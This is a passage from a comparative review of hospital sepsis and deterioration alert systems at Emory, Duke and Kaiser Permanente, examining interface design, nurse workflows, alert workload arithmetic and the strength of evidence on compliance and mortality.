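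The group also published a different version of the card in Amrollahi's (2019) master's thesis, *An Scalable and Interoperable Real-time Software Platform*. This card shows the room number, the sepsis score, a "discharge readiness score" and an arrow for the change over four hours instead of one. A second page shows the top three factors, the score's path over 12 hours and a day of vital signs. A four-hour change is less sensitive to a single odd reading, but slower to reveal a sudden rise. The trends help someone who can't see the patient, because they show whether a fever is new. The thesis doesn't mention the status columns or report any test in which nurses tried both designs.

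### The factors on the back of the card

The software finds the factors by calculating a relevance score for every feature:

relevance of feature i = xᵢ × ∂(risk)/∂xᵢ

The second term is the gradient, which is how fast the risk would change if that feature rose slightly and all the others stayed the same. Multiplying it by the feature's value gives more weight to features that are far from zero. Neural networks usually work with scaled inputs, in which 0 is an average value and 1 is one standard deviation above it. On that scale, a made-up patient might have these values:

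| Feature | Scaled value | Gradient | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| White blood cells | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Platelets | −2 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

The risk is more sensitive to the white cell count than to heart rate, but heart rate comes first because this patient's is much further from average. Platelets contribute to the risk because they are low. If the card read only "platelets", the nurse would have to find out whether the count was high or low, how far it had moved and when the laboratory measured it.

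The calculation is specific to one patient and one hour, which is its main advantage over a fixed list of risk factors. Shashikumar and colleagues give the example of a high white cell count, which is expected just after surgery and may add less to the score then than it would at another time. Similarly, a low temperature together with old age is more worrying than either alone.

The researchers also tested whether the factors reflect what the model actually uses. When they treated ten random features as missing in each hour, the AUC barely changed, at 0.899. Removing each patient's own top factors hour by hour reduced the AUC much more than removing the ten features that mattered most across all patients. So the card does show the inputs that drive the score. The paper sometimes calls these inputs "top causes", which a nurse could misread as causes of the illness. They raise the score, but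 may have nothing to do with why the patient is ill. Experiments with clinicians are needed to find out whether explanations of this kind lead to better decisions.

Laboratory results arrive only when someone orders a test, so a score can rest on old values. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest that when an important factor is out of date, a protocol could prompt staff to repeat the test so the model has a current value. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not try it.

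To check data integrity, reviewers compared the vital signs, laboratory results and other values on the screen with those in PowerChart, the health record that Emory's clinicians used. The publications don't give the number of values compared or mismatched. The check mattered because the software altered some data before scoring them. According to *AIDEx* (Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2020), which describes the platform behind the cards, the software pulled extreme values back to a limit drawn from earlier patients. This stops a typing error from producing an absurd score, but it can also alter a real extreme reading, so a nurse needs to see the original value.

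Missing scores are harder to notice than wrong ones. In one test in Amrollahi's thesis, the software sent the model laboratory values without demographic information. The model returned an error, and the database received no result. This was the intended behavior, and it is safer than producing a score without the necessary data. But a ranked list has no natural place for a patient without a score. Unless the screen marks that patient clearly, a nurse working from the top down may mistake a data fault for low risk.

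The platform also compared each week's data with the data used to develop the model. In a published example, heart rates had a similar distribution in both groups of patients, but blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, did not. A shift like that can make scores less reliable across a whole unit, and a nurse couldn't see it by looking at one card.

### The number of flags in an hour

Lakshman and colleagues report that the system watched about 100 patients a day at Emory's tele-ICU. Shashikumar and colleagues estimate that only 1% to 2% of hourly predictions are followed by sepsis within six hours. Taking 1.5% as the middle value, and a threshold that gives the six-hour figures above, the average hour looks like this:

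| | Sepsis within six hours | No sepsis within six hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.3 | 21.7 | 23 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 76.8 | 77 |
| Total | 1.5 | 98.5 | 100 |

About 23 patients are above the threshold, and one or two of them are about to develop sepsis. The positive predictive value (PPV) is near 6%. It would be about 4% if 1% of hours were truly positive, and about 7% if 2% were. These figures are calculated from the test results because no one has published a count of the flags that Emory's nurses saw.

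The same patients account for many of the 23 flags each hour, so a 12-hour shift brings fewer than 276 separate problems. Someone with a fast heart rate and a recent operation at eight o'clock will usually still have both at nine, so the score stays high. If each hour's result were independent of the last, a patient who never developed sepsis would have only a 5% chance (0.78 to the power of 12) of getting through a shift without a flag. Misses probably cluster too, because a patient whose illness doesn't fit the model's pattern may score low hour after hour.

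Snoozing helps by sparing nurses repeat reviews of the same patient. Suppose that 23 patients are above the threshold in the first hour, and that in each of the next 11 hours 21 of the flags are repeats and two are for new patients. The shift then has 276 flags but only 45 flagged patients. At three minutes per review, going through every flag would take nearly 14 hours, longer than the 12-hour shift, while reviewing each patient once would take two and a quarter hours. The time is saved because the screen keeps a record of what the nurse has done, with no change to the model or its threshold. Shashikumar and colleagues also note that a snooze rule can change the false-alarm rate considerably.

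A nurse may be right to snooze a patient at eight o'clock, but the patient could need attention by eleven. Shashikumar and colleagues mention snoozing for "X hours" without choosing a value for X, and they don't describe what brings a card back. A sensible rule would return the card after a fixed time, or sooner if the score rises or a new factor appears. The designers of Duke University's Sepsis Watch eventually removed their snooze function.

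Ranking helps with a different part of the workload, choosing whom to review first. The AUC of 0.89 gives a rough idea of how well it works. On average, a patient who is about to develop sepsis scores higher than 89% of the others, and so would rank about 12th among 100 patients. Many would rank higher, and a few would rank far lower. A nurse who reviewed only the first five cards would miss a good number of cases, but one who reviewed the top quarter would find most of them.

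The 6% PPV may also understate the model's accuracy, because it counts a flag as false whenever sepsis begins more than six hours later. Shashikumar and colleagues show two patients with pneumonia whom DeepAISE identified nearly 24 and 36 hours before treatment. Most of those early flags would count as false under the six-hour definition. The two patients were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often such long warnings occur. Warnings this early may also be hard to act on, because a nurse who calls a day and a half ahead can ask for little more than closer observation. After a few such calls, a card that will eventually prove right could easily end up snoozed.

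Studies that count cases report much higher figures. The American Medical Association (AMA), in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, describes a tool at five hospitals in Maryland and the District of Columbia. It raised alerts on nearly 32,000 cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. That is about six times DeepAISE's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because one case can span many hours, the hospitals had different patients, and a clinician's confirmation is a different standard from a rule applied to old records. To plan staffing, a tele-ICU needs the number of new patients flagged per shift, which neither figure provides.

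### Evidence from the nurses and later reports

Only one published sentence reports what users thought of the screen. All five tele-ICU nurses who gave an opinion said that usability improved when the developers added the top contributing factors and the workflow features. This is encouraging, because tele-ICU nurses are the right people to ask and they had seen the screen in the setting it was made for, but five opinions are very little evidence. Even if the five had been a random sample of tele-ICU nurses, a unanimous result would be compatible with a true approval rate of about half (the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 100%). The nurses may well have been colleagues of the developers or have helped to set the requirements, and people tend to judge a design more favorably when they asked for it.

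The result also doesn't show how much each of the two additions contributed. The nurses might have liked the columns because they no longer had to remember whom they had reviewed, and been indifferent to the factors. The opposite is equally possible. Shashikumar and colleagues conclude that clearer interpretation of the score, delivered through a workflow-aware screen, did most for user satisfaction, but their data don't support that ranking. To support it, they would have had to show nurses one version with only the factors and another with only the columns.

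There was no control group working without the screen, and the team published no usage log. A log would have been easy to keep, because the software could have recorded the time of every card turn and drag. The team could have used it to check whether nurses looked at the factors before calling, how long cards stayed snoozed and whether anyone opened the screen at four in the morning. Lakshman and colleagues give July 2018 as the implementation date and 2,663 as the number of patients the system covered. That total doesn't show how many patients received different care because of the system.

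The only estimate of benefit to patients comes from old records. Shashikumar and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that giving patients with sepsis antibiotics in the six hours before onset might have improved the share who neither died nor went to a hospice by about 8%. The estimate depends on having adjusted for every important difference between patients treated early and late. It also includes only patients who developed sepsis, so it leaves out the harm from giving antibiotics to the many flagged patients who would not develop it. And it assumes that a prediction leads to treatment, but with this screen, treatment depended on a nurse's response, then a telephone call, then a physician's decision.

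Emory's slides described a planned stepped-wedge trial, in which units start using a system at different times. By 2020, Amrollahi and colleagues were still gathering data for regulatory approval and had begun planning a multicentre trial. Their report appears to be the latest on the Emory platform, and it has no figures on use, treatment times or deaths. They also name the older AISE as the model behind the cards, so it isn't certain which model produced the scores Emory's nurses saw at any given time.

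The DeepAISE study appeared in a journal in 2021. Its abstract, which Physician's Weekly reprints, gives AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90 and false-alarm rates of 0.20 to 0.25 across three health systems. It omits the 2019 abstract's statement that DeepAISE was part of a clinical workflow. Abstracts are short, and adding the third health system may have left no room for the statement, so the omission is not evidence that Emory had switched the screen off.

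Later reviews mostly discuss the model rather than the cards. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) cites AISE for predicting sepsis four to 12 hours ahead. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) repeats DeepAISE's accuracy figures and adds that its risk factors make the predictions more usable for clinicians. The only direct evidence for that claim comes from the five nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a system that the same researchers later built at the University of California San Diego, which sends its alert to nurses, who decide whether to involve a physician.

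## Sepsis Watch at Duke: from a list of scores to a tool for managing work

Duke University Hospital in Durham, North Carolina, started using a sepsis display called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. Nurses on the hospital's rapid response team (RRT), which goes to patients who are getting worse, use it on a tablet to monitor the emergency department from another part of the hospital. This isn't a tele-ICU, but like Emory's nurses, they can't see the patient or start treatment themselves. Duke's researchers also published far more than Emory's did about how staff used the screen, including an account of a redesign soon after launch and interviews with the people at both ends of the phone calls.

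### Why the score went to rapid response nurses

Before Sepsis Watch, Duke had tried sending warnings straight to frontline staff through pop-up messages in the health record, based on the National Early Warning Score. Patient outcomes did not improve. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that a pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. But *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018), an ethnographic study of the Sepsis Watch project before its launch, reports that nurses dismissed 63.4% of the earlier system's alerts.

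Duke's clinicians also doubted that better warnings would be enough, because they thought most failures in sepsis treatment came from poor follow-up. One physician urged the developers to "think beyond detection." The US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) judges hospitals on SEP-1, a sepsis bundle with deadlines at three and six hours. Staff at Duke often completed individual items in the bundle but often missed the later ones. An alert doesn't help when everyone already knows a patient has sepsis but nobody has ordered the repeat lactate test.

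The RRT nurses could take on both detection and follow-up. They had critical care experience, and emergency physicians had no time to watch another app. But the nurses also saw patients all over the hospital and had to drop what they were doing when something urgent came up. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) explains that the developers designed the app for tablets and phones for this reason. They began with the emergency department because 68% of the hospital's sepsis cases arose within 24 hours of a patient's arrival there.

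### From a coloured card to completed treatment

Every hour, the model estimates the chance that a patient will meet Duke's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A separate set of rules checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria. The app shows those patients on black cards and uses red, orange and yellow for high, medium and low risk. At launch, every black or red card was supposed to lead to a phone call. In practice, the work went like this:

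1. The nurse sees a black or red card and opens the patient's health record to read the notes, laboratory results, vital signs and medications.
2. The nurse phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient in the emergency department.
3. The physician decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis. The nurse may not make the diagnosis.
4. The nurse moves the card to the list that matches the decision. If the physician has chosen treatment, timers start for the three-hour and six-hour parts of the bundle.
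5. The nurse looks for missing items and calls the physician or the bedside nurse about them. A note in the health record tells the admitting physician what remains to be done.

Before launch, the software ran on live data for three months while staff outside the project worked as usual. On an average day, it found about 14 patients who met the sepsis criteria and seven at high risk. About two-thirds of the cards requiring a call therefore came from fixed rules and needed no prediction. The total was roughly ten cards per 12-hour shift, far fewer than the 45 flagged patients in the worked example for Emory.

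A card turned red when the score passed 60%, and at that threshold the positive predictive value (PPV) was 20%. If that figure applies to patients, only one or two of the seven red cards each day were correct. The PPV was far below 60%, so the score isn't a literal probability. A nurse who saw "60%" might reasonably expect most such patients to develop sepsis, but most did not. The designers replaced the continuous score with colours to reduce mental effort, and the colours also make this mistake less likely. However, a patient who has only just passed the threshold looks the same as one far above it.

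### Two versions of the interface

Sendak and colleagues first thought of Sepsis Watch as a dashboard for displaying the model's output. Interface designers met repeatedly with RRT nurses, and the app gained lists, comments and treatment tracking. A second version followed in January 2019.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | Screening, Watchlist, Treatment | Triage, Screened, Monitoring, Treatment |
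| Patients set aside | Hidden by a 12-hour snooze | Visible at all times |
| Comments | Up to 80 characters, only when moving a patient between lists | Up to 200 characters, for any patient |
| Bundle items | Flagged when complete | Flagged when ordered and when complete |

The 12-hour snooze was a poor fit for an emergency department. Among patients who developed sepsis there between March and August 2018, the median stay in the department was 11.6 hours, so a snooze could hide a patient for the rest of the visit. It also lasted as long as a nurse's shift, so the next nurse could take over the tablet without seeing the patient on it. At Emory, by contrast, a snoozed card stayed on the screen in a separate column. Duke's second version moved patients who needed no further evaluation to the Screened list, where anyone could look at them again.

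The Monitoring list held patients who needed further evaluation. It resembles the column missing from Emory's screen, one for patients whose nurse has called but whose results or diagnosis are still uncertain.

The new flag for ordered items helps the RRT nurse decide whom to call. If nobody has ordered an antibiotic, that nurse needs to call a physician. If someone has ordered it but the patient hasn't received it, the bedside nurse can solve the problem. The developers changed the call procedure to match. At first, the RRT nurse called a charge nurse, who managed patients arriving in the department and was supposed to pass the message on. After feedback from staff, the RRT nurse called the patient's bedside nurse directly.

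Some of these changes began with a workaround, a standard paper form that the RRT nurses had been using alongside the tablet. The developers took its use as a sign of what the app lacked, and added the longer comments and the new flags without trying to eliminate the form. Nurses could also suggest changes through a two-minute survey bookmarked on the tablet, and a committee of nurses, physicians and administrators approved each change.

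By the second version, much of the app tracked the staff's work. It recorded which patients had been triaged, what the physician had decided and which treatments were still missing. The designers later made the graph of each patient's risk over time less prominent, even though the tool was built around a predictive model.

### What nurses and physicians thought

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight RRT nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019. The nurses liked the app and found the colours and tabs easy to follow. One compared it to using an iPhone. They also trusted the model more than the physicians did and thought it better than the earlier warning score.

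The physicians' main complaint was about the calls. One said that every call disrupted the workflow and was even less helpful when it brought no new information. Another could "pretty much bet" on a call an hour after ordering blood cultures. This complaint is plausible because the model's inputs include actions that clinicians take when they suspect sepsis, such as measuring lactate or giving antibiotics. These inputs were included because they made the predictions more accurate, but they also mean that a physician's own suspicion can raise the score and prompt a nurse to call that physician. An accuracy test would count the flag as a success even though the physician already suspected sepsis.

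The two groups may also have judged the model on different patients. One RRT nurse, who worked in the cardiac intensive care unit, had seen patients arrive there after Sepsis Watch flagged them. Patients flagged in error would seldom have ended up on that unit. Emergency physicians saw the false alarms, such as flare-ups of chronic lung disease, and one recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without a Sepsis Watch call. The implementation team had also given the nurses data on the programme's success, and several physicians asked for similar feedback on cases they had missed.

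The interviews covered only eight nurses and seven physicians, and department leaders had invited them. Three of the nurses and one of the physicians had a stake in the result because they had helped develop the programme. Still, the physicians' criticism is specific enough to be useful, and they had less reason than the nurses to defend the design.

The physicians did not want the pop-ups back. They said automated alerts slowed them down and were easier to ignore, whereas a person on the phone got their attention immediately and caused less alarm fatigue. But calls work because they are hard to ignore, so an unnecessary one from the nurse filtering the alerts disrupts physicians more than an unnecessary pop-up would.

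Timing made the problem worse because a call was useful only after the physician had examined the patient but before they had recognised sepsis or finished the bundle. Nurses sometimes delayed calls about high-risk patients until more information appeared in the chart. If the physician was resuscitating someone, reaching the physician could then take another hour or two. With a model that predicts four hours ahead, these delays can use up much of the warning time.

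After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call when the emergency team had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. This removed the calls physicians had the least reason to want. It also made the nurse's chart review necessary, because the nurse could tell only from the chart whether a call could be skipped.

### The nurses' unseen work

Nurses started that chart review, which the developers hadn't planned, because physicians asked questions that the nurses couldn't answer from the app. Before phoning, the nurses read about the patient's symptoms and treatment, and some opened with a detail from the chart to show that they knew the case. They also avoided calling during shift changes, asked whether it was a good time to talk, and grouped patients from the same area into one call.

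Elish and Watkins, social scientists who studied Sepsis Watch, call this "repair work" in *Repairing Innovation*. They argue that a new system breaks existing relationships, which people then have to mend before the system can function. The RRT nurses had previously had little contact with emergency physicians. Now they had to phone unfamiliar senior doctors about patients the nurses hadn't seen, which reversed the usual chain of command. One nurse recalled thinking, "Are you kidding me?", according to Hao's (2023) account of the study, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*. Some physicians feared that rejecting a warning would expose them to a lawsuit if the patient later developed sepsis.

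Much of the nurses' repair work was emotional, since they had to judge a physician's mood and choose words that wouldn't cause offence. Elish and Watkins argue that organisations undervalue this labour because they give most of the credit for innovation to the people who build the technology. The work also takes time. If reviewing a chart and making a call took ten minutes, 21 cards a day would take three and a half hours of nursing time before any follow-up on treatment. Duke has published no timings for these tasks, but it has estimated that the whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, excluding work by students and other trainees.

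Tactful calling can also conflict with speed. Hao reports that nurses decided to call once a day about several high-risk patients, when physicians were least busy. Sandhu and colleagues describe grouping by area but no daily limit, which fits more easily with a three-hour bundle. Both kinds of grouping delay some calls, so a safe version would need a limit on how long a red or black card could go without one.

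### A low priority for explanations

Duke's cards did not explain the score, whereas Emory's showed the factors behind each one. Duke's clinical leaders gave interpretability low priority and were willing to give it up for a higher PPV. They reasoned that sepsis has many causes but the treatment protocol is largely the same for all of them. Sendak and colleagues add that physicians routinely rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, and that methods for explaining this type of neural network were unreliable.

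The argument about treatment holds only for patients who have sepsis. The physician on the phone usually wants to know whether this patient has it, so the reason for the flag matters. A fast heart rate and rapid breathing might come from lung disease, while a new fever with falling blood pressure would be harder to dismiss. In the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients*, Dina Sarro, a nurse who co-led the RRT, recalls having no good answer when physicians asked why the model had flagged their patients.

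Some staff made up their own explanations. One nurse wrongly believed that the software searched the record for keywords. A doctor told colleagues to trust the system because it was probably smarter than clinicians. The developers changed the training and documentation after learning of such beliefs.

The nurses couldn't say why a score was high, so they described the symptoms and test results that made sepsis plausible. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's output need not be explainable as long as clinicians can justify the decisions they make with it. Duke's experience partly supports this, since the system stayed in use, but it doesn't show that explanations would have been useless. A list of factors might have shortened the chart review or shown which flags came from a physician's own orders. Duke never compared versions with and without one.

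The developers gave staff a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, partly inspired by drug labels, instead of explaining individual scores. The sheet lists the model's purpose, accuracy and limits. It also includes a warning against using the model in an ICU without further evaluation, because the developers neither trained nor tested it on ICU patients. A tele-ICU could borrow Duke's lists and calling routine, but it would need a different model or a new validation of this one.

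### Duke's figures on compliance and deaths

Will Ratliff, who managed the programme at Duke, told a 2019 conference that bundle compliance averaged 28% from 2016 to the third quarter of 2018 and reached 63% over the next two quarters, according to Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch* describes a twofold improvement in the three-hour part of the bundle.

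The comparison had no control group, and the long earlier average could hide an improvement that was already under way. The later period also begins in October 2018, about five weeks before the launch. Hospitals calculate their SEP-1 results from a random sample of charts each quarter, and Ratliff's reported remarks don't include how many charts were sampled.

A different measure gives a much higher starting point. Sendak and colleagues examined 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department between March and August 2018, before the launch:

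| Measure before Sepsis Watch | Result |
|---|---|
| Blood cultures within three hours | 89.8% |
| Lactate test within three hours | 77.3% |
| Antibiotics within three hours | 62.2% |
| All three within three hours | 50.9% |
| Died in hospital | 8.9% |

Compliance can't double from a baseline of 51%. The two baselines probably differ because they cover different patients, periods and bundle items, so "doubled" describes the official SEP-1 figure, not how often emergency patients received these three items. A 2025 review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, mistakenly presents the pre-launch figures for antibiotics and cultures as evidence that the system improved compliance.

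The app's weekly compliance figures for the committee also left out patients whose sepsis the physician had not accepted, because they covered only patients whom nurses had moved to the Treatment list. Duke Health describes the timer as starting when a physician decides to treat, so it would not count time spent trying to reach that physician. The committee did track how long cards stayed in Triage, which would reveal some of this delay.

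The claims about deaths are weaker still. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* projects that Sepsis Watch could save eight lives a month, or 48 over six months. In the baseline group, 122 emergency department patients died over the same length of time. Unless the projection included many patients elsewhere in the hospital, Sepsis Watch would have had to prevent nearly 40% of those deaths. Hao reports a dramatic fall in deaths, based on anecdotal evidence from managers and clinicians. A marketing case study, *Duke Health Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, claims a 31% reduction in observed mortality.

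A formal evaluation was supposed to settle these questions. Duke University's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, the trial's registration, lists the study as complete, with 32,003 patients in a single group that received the intervention. The developers had decided against randomising patients, partly because the small team of trained nurses would have carried what they learned from one group to the other. They planned a before-and-after comparison instead, with bundle compliance as the main outcome and deaths as a secondary one. As of November 2020, the results were due in 2021, but Duke appears not to have published them.

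Even if outcomes clearly improved, the cause would be uncertain. Royer (2020), in a research summary also titled *Repairing Innovation*, notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped by keeping sepsis in physicians' minds, with or without the model. One physician interviewed by Sandhu and colleagues described imagining "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down and waiting for their call. Such vigilance could benefit patients the model never flagged.

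A randomised trial of a simpler tool suggests that reminders can work without a prediction. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, software monitored patients whose clinicians already suspected sepsis and paged staff when they were at risk of missing the three-hour deadline. The pages led staff to order and deliver the bundle more often, but the trial was too small to show whether they reduced deaths. Although the trial tested a different system, its results make the tracking half of Sepsis Watch a credible explanation for any rise in compliance at Duke.

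### The model at Summa Health

The strongest recent evidence on Sepsis Watch is about its model. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 emergency visits to Summa Health, a community health system, in 2020 and 2021. The area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites. In Duke's own tests, the AUC was 0.882 on records from 2014 and 2015, and 0.943 on emergency visits from 2018.

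Valan and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.177 to 0.252. This measure is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity. The model ranks patients well, but sepsis is uncommon among emergency patients, so false alarms outnumber correct ones at most useful thresholds. A nurse at Summa would therefore have much the same filtering to do as a nurse at Duke.

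The Summa test used old records and involved no nurses, calls or treatment decisions. Elish had attributed much of Duke's success to its highly local development and questioned whether anyone could simply build such a system in one place and install it in another. The Summa results show that the model can work on another hospital's records, but not whether another hospital could reproduce the working relationships around it.

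### SEP-1 compliance and deaths

Even if Duke's rise in compliance was real and Sepsis Watch caused it, it may not have reduced deaths. Ford, Morrison and Kyaw (2025) reviewed 17 observational studies of the SEP-1 measure in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*. Twelve compared patients who received compliant care with patients who didn't, and only five of those found a significant benefit. Another five compared deaths before and after hospitals adopted SEP-1. One found a benefit, but it hadn't adjusted for existing trends. Ford and colleagues found no moderate- or high-level evidence that SEP-1 reduces deaths.

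One reason is that patients with complicated illnesses are both harder to treat on schedule and more likely to die. Chanu Rhee and colleagues examined this in 590 patients at four teaching hospitals, in a study reported in CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle*. At first, compliance looked protective, with 11.9% of patients dying compared with 16.1% of those whose care was noncompliant. The noncompliant group was older, however, and had more septic shock, confusion and other acute illnesses. As the researchers adjusted for these differences, the apparent benefit disappeared:

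| Adjustment | Odds ratio for death with compliant care (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 (0.37 to 0.98) |
| Age, other demographics and existing illnesses | 0.71 (0.42 to 1.18) |
| Also source of infection | 0.71 (0.43 to 1.20) |
| Also severity of illness | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.49) |
| Also other signs of complexity | 1.08 (0.61 to 1.91) |

The last interval includes both substantial benefit and substantial harm, so the study doesn't prove that the bundle is useless. But it shows how a hospital could attribute better outcomes to better care when its cases were just easier.

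The bundle also mixes treatments with tests. A patient who receives antibiotics within an hour still fails the measure if they miss a repeat lactate test, even though receiving everything just before the deadline counts as a pass. Hospitals can therefore raise their scores through steps that have little direct effect on survival. 2 Minute Medicine's *Sepsis performance measure implementation not associated with clinical outcomes improvement* summarises a study of 54,255 emergency visits in which lactate testing within three hours rose by 23.7 percentage points after SEP-1 began, but mortality hardly changed.

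Some of the extra treatment also goes to people who don't need it. In the trial of reminder pages, many patients had no positive cultures, and clinicians often stopped antibiotics early. Duke's planned evaluation sensibly included measures of overtreatment.

There are still reasons to use compliance as an outcome. Hospitals can measure it quickly, and CMS has decided to tie payment to it. Duke's team also aimed only to manage sepsis better and did not promise fewer deaths. Antibiotics, the item most likely to affect survival, were the weakest of the three in Duke's baseline, so the hospital had room to make a meaningful improvement.

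Duke would need a large study to detect such an improvement in the death rate. With 1,377 patients before the launch and the same number after, the margin of error on the change in mortality would be about plus or minus two percentage points. A fall from 8.9% to 7.9% would mean about 14 fewer deaths in six months, but a study of that size couldn't distinguish it from chance.

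## Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor: scores removed from bedside screens

Kaiser Permanente Northern California runs a warning system called the Advance Alert Monitor (AAM) in all 21 of its hospitals. It covers adults on general wards and step-down units, which provide care between ward and ICU level. Its score estimates the chance that a patient will need an unplanned transfer to the ICU, or die on the ward, within the next 12 hours. Kaiser first showed the score on clinicians' screens in two hospitals. When it extended the programme to the other 19, it removed the score from clinicians' screens and sent it to remote nurses, who phone the hospital much as Duke's nurses phone the emergency department.

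Unlike the Emory and Duke systems, AAM has a large published comparison of deaths with and without it. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes both the model and the results.

### The score

The model is a logistic regression based on 649,418 hospital stays, about 3% of which included a deterioration. Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, neurological status, time already spent in hospital and two composite scores. LAPS2 measures how unstable the patient is now, and COPS2 measures chronic illness over the past year. A stable patient with heart failure and kidney disease can have a low LAPS2 and a high COPS2.

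An alert goes out when the estimated risk reaches 8%. The model has an AUC of 0.82. At that threshold, it catches 49% of deteriorations and raises one new alert a day for every 35 patients. It doesn't score patients who are already in the ICU or who have chosen comfort care only.

### Two hospitals with the score on the screen

The pilot began in South San Francisco in November 2013 and in Sacramento the following April. Every six hours, the software wrote the AAM score, the LAPS2 severity-of-illness score and the COPS2 comorbidity score into the patient list that clinicians already used. It sent no message, so a rapid response team nurse had to remember to check the list.

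*Piloting electronic medical record–based early detection of inpatient deterioration in community hospitals* (2016) reports 3,881 alerts for 1,413 patients over about two years, or nearly three per flagged patient. South San Francisco averaged two alerts a day and Sacramento four. Nurses sometimes wrote vital signs on paper and typed them in later, and the servers caused further delays. The team allowed up to two hours for late data and about two more for staff to organise a response, which left roughly eight of the 12 hours of warning.

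Hospital leaders would not approve the pilot until clinicians knew what to do about an alert. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. The rapid response team (RRT) nurse took fresh vital signs, assessed the patient and informed the physician, the social worker and the bedside nurse. A hospitalist, a physician who cares for inpatients, then examined the patient and wrote down the main risk and a plan. At first this record was a long checklist of organ systems, which annoyed physicians who already knew the patient. The team revised it more than 30 times before settling on a short note.

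Staff had to evaluate 10 to 12 flagged patients to find one who would deteriorate, a positive predictive value of 8% to 10%. Clinicians had agreed beforehand that this workload was acceptable.

Some of them also used the scores in a way nobody had planned, "chasing the alert" by stepping in when a score was rising but still below 8%. Some of their patients never reached the threshold, and others were already being treated when they did. This was possible only because the score was on the screen. Dummett and colleagues give no counts, so it may have been a habit of a few enthusiasts.

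### Why Kaiser removed the display

*What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports that when Kaiser expanded the pilot, it took the scores off frontline dashboards and placed a remote nurse between the software and the RRT. Nobody had suggested stopping the pilot, and many other Kaiser hospitals had asked to join. The team's wish list had included scores on additional dashboards, trend lines and messages to the RRT nurse's phone.

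| | Pilot | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| New scores | Every six hours | Every hour |
| Where they appear | Clinicians' patient list | Remote nurses' dashboard |
| Who responds first | RRT nurse who checks the list | Remote nurse who reviews the chart |
| Tracking of the response | No tool for it | Remote nurse rechecks the chart |

Escobar and colleagues say the results were hidden to limit alert fatigue, but the number of alerts alone doesn't make this reason very convincing. At one new alert a day per 35 patients, a bedside nurse with four patients would receive one about every 17 twelve-hour shifts. If one in ten were correct, as in the pilot, the nurse would receive a correct alert roughly once in 175 shifts. AAM alerts alone would give that nurse little reason for fatigue, but they would add to the ward's other alarms, as would a score that changed hourly beside each patient's name.

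Bedside staff's lack of practice with the alerts seems a better argument for keeping the scores off their screens. The remote nurses handle about 16,000 alerts a year, or one every 33 minutes across the 21 hospitals, so they have far more chance to learn which ones matter. One remote team can also serve all the hospitals, which makes round-the-clock cover more affordable.

The pilot had also raised a legal concern. A score in the chart is clinical information, and a physician who does not act on it could face a malpractice claim. Showing the score to fewer people makes it clearer who has to respond. The score is also easy to misread. After Kaiser moved the calculation into its health record software, the alert threshold became a score of 5, which still meant an 8% risk but which a bedside nurse could have read as 5%.

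### From an alert to a care plan

When a patient's risk score reaches the threshold, a remote nurse sees the alert, reads the chart and phones the RRT nurse at the patient's hospital to review the case together. The RRT nurse then assesses the patient and consults the hospitalist, who can start a rescue protocol, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. The rescue protocol may include moving the patient to the ICU before the transfer becomes an emergency. The remote nurse later checks the chart to confirm that the team followed through.

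*Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that RRT nurses have three hours to respond to an alert and that compliance has stayed above 90%. Kaiser measures compliance by looking for a standard phrase in the health record, so the figure reflects timely documentation more than the quality of the response. An AAM alert is a forecast, so it allows a much longer response time than a cardiac arrest does. In the pilot, AAM alerts had lower priority than emergency calls and ordinary RRT calls.

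Some patients who are getting worse would not want intensive care. *Early detection of critical illness outside the intensive care unit* (Granich, Sutton and colleagues, 2016) describes how the pilot hospitals included supportive care in the response for this reason. Social workers checked that each patient had someone to make decisions if the patient no longer could, and helped patients and families clarify what they wanted from treatment. *Guidelines on Recognizing and Responding to Clinical Deterioration Outside the ICU* (Honarmand and Sebat) also suggests that responders should know how to elicit a patient's goals, though it rates the evidence as low certainty. A correct alert can therefore lead to a conversation and a changed care plan without a transfer to intensive care.

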